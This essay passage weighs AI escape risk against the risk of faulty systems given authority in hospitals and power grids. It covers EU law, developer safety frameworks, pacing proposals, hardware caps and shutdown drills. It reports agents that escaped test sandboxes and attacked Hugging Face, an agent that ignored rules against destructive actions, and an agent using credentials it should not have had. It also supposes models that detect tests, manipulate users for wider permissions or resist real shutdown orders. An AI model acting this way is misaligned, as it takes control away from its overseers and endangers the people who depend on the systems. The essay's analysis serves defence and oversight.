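The larger risk does not always deserve the next pound or hour of work. Suppose a programme halves the yearly chance of the medical fault, from 10% to 5%, and so saves 500 expected lives a year. If extinction has a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000, its expected loss is 400,000 lives a year. An equally expensive programme would do as much good by reducing that risk by only 1/800.

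There may be no way to tell whether a programme has reduced escape risk. A hospital can count its errors before and after a repair, but researchers can't count extinctions, so they have to judge progress from smaller signs, such as whether a model behaves well when its input suggests nobody is watching. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over to stronger ones, much current research may barely reduce the risk. Some of it could even add to the risk by helping developers build more capable systems sooner. Someone may therefore prefer to fund the repair because they doubt that available methods can reduce escape risk, even if they don't think that risk is small.

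### What 2025 and 2026 should change

The attack on Hugging Face should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident in their view. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents and knew about isolation and restricted access, yet it resumed testing after several warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that known methods would have worked if OpenAI had applied them properly. But their view requires companies to apply these methods reliably, and OpenAI failed to do so despite being one of the best-resourced developers.

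The same attack is also some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The agents misbehaved while they were still clumsy enough for people to catch, and OpenAI could switch them off. Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith expected failures like this to come first and to teach researchers something. Early failures help only if people act on them, so OpenAI's slow response is less encouraging.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments have since shown AI beating elite debaters on political questions and professional canvassers at raising money. This weakens the broader claim that human persuaders are already near the limit. The results don't refute the narrower prediction, because giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is hardly against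 anyone's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test for that reason.

Evidence on whether AI agents can work independently for long periods is mixed. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither it nor the code. They still accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But an August 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's list reports early evidence, from two case studies, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are a small sample, and models released since may do better.

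The outages of November 2026 are a partial test of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Several large services failed within a week, and hospitals, airlines and offices recovered without lasting collapse. But a single recovery is weak evidence against a slow decline, because a weakening society would also recover at first. Large failures that take longer and longer to repair would be better evidence of decline. Microsoft's outage lasted longer than a similar one it had about a year earlier, but two outages are too few to establish a trend.

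## How each risk changes safety priorities

Ministries and hospitals must decide which systems to approve and which safeguards to pay for, even though nobody knows which risk is greater, but the mechanism behind each risk suggests where people can intervene. In the small model of authority, escape risk depends on S, what a system gains for itself. People can reduce it by building capable systems that do not seek power, or by staying able to withdraw authority faster than a system gains it. Delegated-authority risk depends on how much authority people grant and how much damage a system can do with it before anyone stops it.

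### What each mechanism calls for

Developers are responsible for the main measures against escape risk. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue what people intend, even when nobody is watching. Developers can set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before work on it continues. Protecting the weights keeps thieves, or the model itself, from starting copies that the developer cannot switch off. Slowing or pausing development gives researchers more time for all of this.

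None of these measures would have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. MCAS had no aims of its own, was far below any capability threshold and could not copy itself. Boeing could have given it less authority and tested it on crews who had never heard of it, using a false sensor reading. When many sites share a system, the supplier can also send each new version to a few customers first. The sites can buy from different suppliers, keep a fallback and practise shutting the system down.

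No experiment has ranked these measures, so the table gives judgements based on how each risk works.

| Measure | Effect on escape risk | Effect on delegated-authority risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Large, if its lessons carry over to stronger systems | Small, because malfunctions and poor supervision remain |
| Capability thresholds | Large, if tests detect an ability in time | Small, because limited systems stay below them |
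| Protecting model weights | Large against copies outside the developer's control | Very small |
| Slower or paused development | Moderate, depending on how developers use the time | Small for systems already in use |
| Limits on access and authority | Moderate, and weaker as capability rises | Large |
| Testing in the place of use | Small, since a capable system may recognise a test | Large |
| Staged updates | Small | Large, except for faults that stay dormant |
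| Varied suppliers | Mixed, since more developers need watching | Large, if their products fail differently |
| Fallbacks and trained staff | Moderate, because people can afford to withdraw authority | Large |
| Practised shutdown | Moderate, while the operator still controls the machines | Large |
| Incident reports and outside inspection | Moderate | Moderate |

Limits on access reduce the harm from both a misaligned system and one that merely malfunctions, so an operator can impose them before anyone knows which is more likely. Stix and colleagues recommend removing every affordance that a task does not need, then working through what the AI could do with those that remain.

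### Two regimes in European law

The European Union's AI Act already divides in roughly this way, though it doesn't use these terms. One regime covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy, tools and number of users. The annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

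The other regime covers high-risk uses, whatever the size of the model. These include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers must keep logs, show that the system is accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The Act also requires them to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

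The forecasting model that serves forty grid operators would fall only under the high-risk regime. If training it took 10^20 operations, a hypothetical but generous figure, it would be below the threshold for presuming systemic risk by a factor of 100,000. Forty customers is also far below the threshold of 10,000, but these customers supply whole regions, so the number of business customers is a poor guide to how many people depend on them. One product can also fall under both regimes. The European Commission explains that an AI agent may count as a high-risk system while the model inside it carries systemic risk.

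The two regimes are on different timetables. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start the same day, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the postponement mainly because the technical standards were late, not because it judged escape risk to be greater.

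Enforcement of the EU AI Act has been cautious so far. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises compliance with the Act, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies do report incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Formal investigations may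 follow in December or January, according to anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg and cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

The Act may also have a gap on escape risk, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that the Act covers such incidents, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Rules that take effect when a model goes on the market suit a faulty controller, which can do little harm before it is installed, but a capable agent may do harm while still in the laboratory.

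### Developers' frameworks and control-room guidance

Leading developers mostly base their safety frameworks on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also link safeguards to capabilities. As Stix and colleagues note, Google DeepMind and some other developers have committed to assessing abilities that could help a model undermine human control.

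In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI, test it away from live equipment, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure the plant can keep running if the AI fails. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

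A model could stay below every threshold in OpenAI's framework and still be unfit for a control room. A well-run power station could use a model whose developer has let someone steal the weights. A grid operator cannot inspect how a model was trained, and a developer often does not know which equipment its model's answers will end up controlling, so they have to share some information. Thapa and colleagues recommend a bill of materials for AI, which lists the models, data and software inside a product. With such lists, forty operators who had bought from ten suppliers could find out that all ten products ran on the same model.

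Developers' frameworks are also hard to enforce from outside. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds companies' risk reports revealing and sometimes embarrassing, but he thinks an unwilling company could satisfy the reporting requirement without disclosing much. He cites as evidence that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with a California law while keeping its own policy.

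In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments take over part of this work by regulating leading models the way the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. None of the four covers a mediocre system that fails in a vital job. FAA oversight has also failed, as when the agency certified the 737 MAX and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. A regulator that relies on a company's account of its own product can miss what the company missed or hid.

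### The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

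The same month, Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) what developers could do with extra time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes one or two more years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His argument assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

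He proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators at once, and OpenAI followed.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, from November to at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research has continued, and Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News,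 2026). After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (La Nación) reports that Amodei would like the law to make every leading developer wait longer, for 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and work on each one cannot begin until the previous one is available to help. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75%. The effect is smaller if research can continue with older models during the wait. Waiting also doesn't change how much each model improves the next, so if each gain leads to a larger one, as in the earlier feedback loop example, the gains still grow without levelling off, only more slowly. The benefit comes from what researchers and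 evaluators learn during the wait, and from the developer's willingness to stop if they find something bad.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks that the most promising basis for such limits is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a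 probability of 1/8, its perplexity is

*1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4*

This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words, and a lower number means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it may not reflect the abilities that matter most for escape. A model that learns through practice to use tools or persist after repeated failures may become much more dangerous without predicting text any better. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent. OpenAI also wants developers to show that they can monitor a model before it goes beyond the first limit, which seems closer to what people need to know.

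### Opponents of a slowdown

President Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax and argues that slowing American companies would help China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and cites Meta's delay of an AI agent as an example. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, supports independent tests of dangerous abilities but opposes rules that would let today's leading companies control the most advanced AI. The Indian Express, which reports all these views, also quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who thinks pacing is far too weak and wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on more powerful AI.

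In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that developers can build it safely. The first reason does not apply to a moratorium that includes those states. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined.

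Sceptics also point out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its shares went on sale, and it kept releasing products. The newsletter's writer accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough and which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, and Anthropic has begun working with some. According to thezvi, their access still falls short of what the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

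This dispute matters little for delegated-authority risk, because a six-week delay in training does not remove any permissions from a system already in use in a hospital or control room.

### A grid operator's choice

Suppose a grid operator that serves 10,000 megawatts (MW) of demand wants an AI to help in emergencies when it must disconnect some districts to keep power on in the rest. The operator can let the AI advise, act once somebody approves, or act alone on up to 2% of demand (200 MW). The times in the table are invented.

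| | Advises | Acts with approval | Acts alone within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI can operate | Nothing | Switches, after a person agrees | Switches, up to 200 MW |
| Time to disconnect a district | 2 minutes | 45 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Likely failure | Staff follow bad advice | Staff approve without checking | The AI cuts off 200 MW by mistake |

If the AI only gives advice, staff still operate the switches themselves and stay in practice. Having the AI issue commands for staff to approve is faster, but people who approve commands all day may come to trust them too readily, as the radiologists did with suggested grades. The case for letting the AI act alone depends on how often 45 seconds is too slow.

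Say that twice a year the grid needs a cut of 150 MW within ten seconds. If the cut comes too late, 2,000 MW goes dark for three hours and customers lose 6,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). An AI that waits for people misses both emergencies, which costs 12,000 MWh a year. One that acts alone and handles nine out of ten correctly loses 1,200 MWh. But it also makes mistakes, each of which cuts off the full 200 MW for an hour. Leaving aside the small cost of correct cuts, the operator still gains if the number of mistakes a year is below

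*(12,000 − 1,200) ÷ 200 = 54*

If such emergencies come only once in ten years, the limit falls to about three mistakes a year. Most grids already have simple relays that disconnect load when frequency drops, and these handle many of the fastest emergencies. The lower number may therefore be more realistic, and approval or advice would often be better.

#### Where the cap belongs

The operator could write the 2% limit into the AI's instructions, but PocketOS had also given its agent explicit rules against destructive actions. A separate device between the AI and the switches is much safer. It adds up the load that the AI has disconnected and blocks any command that would take the total above 200 MW. The cap holds even if the AI completely misunderstands the grid, and nobody has to predict the fault in advance. Thapa and colleagues call this general approach bounded deployment, which combines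 narrow permissions, isolation, human approval and a way to undo what the AI has done.

The cap must apply to the total power cut, not to each command. MCAS had a limit on each movement of the stabiliser but could repeat the movement. Only staff should be able to reset the total. They should also exclude circuits that supply hospitals and water pumps, because the harm from losing 200 MW can vary greatly depending on who loses it. The cap doesn't protect the grid when the AI fails to make a necessary cut, so the operator has to keep the relays.

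A cap that is safe for one operator may be unsafe if every operator uses the same model. Suppose operators with a combined load of 300,000 MW, roughly that of continental Europe's connected grid, all let the same AI disconnect up to 2% of their load. A shared fault could disconnect 6,000 MW at once. European operators hold fast reserves for a sudden imbalance of about 3,000 MW, so the fault could endanger the whole grid even if every operator obeyed its own cap. A regulator would also have to limit the total load that the AI could disconnect across all operators.

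#### Why a capable system weakens the guarantee

A limited system makes errors without regard to the cap, so its worst case is usually a 200 MW cut at a bad time. A highly capable, misaligned system might choose how and when to use its 200 MW. It might also have influence outside the device, such as through the advice it gives engineers or the software it helps them write. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting wider permissions. After a year of excellent service, a request to raise the cap to 5% would look reasonable.

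The device may also have flaws, because people designed it. OpenAI's sandbox was a limit outside the model too, and OpenAI's agents found a way through it. A cap on a capable system is still worth having, because it makes harm more difficult and gives people time to notice. But the operator can no longer treat 200 MW as the most it could lose. The operator also needs evidence about the model's aims and abilities, which only the developer and outside evaluators can provide.

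### Where the priorities conflict

#### Fast patches and careful changes

A patch is an update that repairs a flaw. Patching quickly protects against escape risk, because an AI needs unrepaired flaws to break into other systems. But a bad patch can stop thousands of machines at once, so changes must also be made carefully to protect against common-cause failure.

AI is finding software flaws faster, which has worsened the conflict between patching quickly and testing patches fully. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A security specialist quoted in the article says that emergency patches often go into core infrastructure within hours, without full testing. But delaying patches can also be dangerous. On 21 October,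 researchers' AI systems helped reveal serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. CISA urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline, as IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports.

The evidence that this rush caused November's outages is incomplete, though several officials and experts blame it. Microsoft's outage came from a defective fix, but the company did not say what the fix was for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The ground stop began with a router installation.

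The right delay depends on the flaw. Suppose one day of testing lowers the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2% to 1%, and a break-in would cost five times as much as an outage. The day of testing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during that day is below

*1% ÷ 5 = 0.2%*

For most flaws it probably is. The Business Times reports about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. An operator that can identify the urgent ones can patch them at once and test the others properly. Staging helps with both, since a supplier can patch a small share of machines within the hour and the rest once those have run safely. Staging would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which stayed dormant for months.

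#### Many suppliers and few frontier developers

Using several suppliers limits how many systems can fail from the same cause. But each additional frontier developer adds to escape risk, because there is another set of weights to protect and another laboratory to inspect. If each developer independently had a 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the annual chance that at least one would do so would be about 3% with three developers and 26% with thirty.

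Having only a few developers creates other dangers. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of companies control oversight. With fewer developers, more hospitals and banks would also rely on the same model. A security specialist notes in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) that a small group of platforms already supports many everyday services.

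A government could restrict frontier development and still encourage variety among narrow systems, because most infrastructure tasks do not need a frontier model. Forty grid operators, for example, could buy forecasting models from ten makers, none of which could build anything that might escape. This approach fails if all ten makers build on the same frontier model, which is another reason to require a bill of materials.

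#### Withholding a capable model

A developer or regulator may withhold a capable model because it might escape, and a weaker one may then replace it. In a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions, the capable model would miss 10 dangerous prescriptions a year and the weaker one 30, so withholding the capable model would lead to 20 more misses a year. Withholding a model can also deprive defenders of a tool. Amodei argues that well-directed AI will be among the best protections against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.

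The hospital can often reduce the conflict by changing the AI's job instead of the model. Checking prescriptions requires no internet access, no power to change records and no memory from one patient to the next. A capable model with none of these has little opportunity to gain influence, and pharmacists can keep the final decision. If a job requires wide access, a weaker model under firm limits may be the better choice despite its extra errors, as long as the hospital can recover from them. If neither model is good enough, the hospital can leave the work to people or conventional software.

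### Measures that serve both risks

Narrow permissions, working fallbacks, outside inspection and incident reports are worthwhile whichever risk is greater. For example, a report that an agent used a credential it should not have had is useful both to researchers studying misalignment and to companies that have left similar credentials unsecured. Near misses need full reports too. The Lion Air crew who landed safely did not fully record what had happened to them.

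Shutdown drills may be the most neglected of these measures. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an organisation gives agents any access to its systems. The organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they have lost all access and stopped all activity. An agent's acknowledgement of the order proves little if the software around it still lets it use its tools. The drill must also include agents working together, because testing one agent at a time can miss what a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face can do.

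In a shutdown drill, the operator would cancel the agents' credentials, stop their processes, and look for tasks they had scheduled or handed to other programs. It should record how long this takes, because a faulty system does more damage the longer it runs. The people who run the drill should not depend on the same AI to tell them whether it worked. A highly capable system might obey in a drill but resist a real order, so a successful drill is much better evidence about a limited system. Even with a highly capable system, though, a drill can reveal forgotten accounts and missing off switches while they are still easy to fix.

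The drill should continue after the agents have stopped. A grid operator could run one ordinary shift a month without its AI, with staff balancing supply and demand by hand. If they struggle, the operator has become too dependent on the AI to withdraw its authority safely. It can then retrain staff before it has to do so in an emergency.
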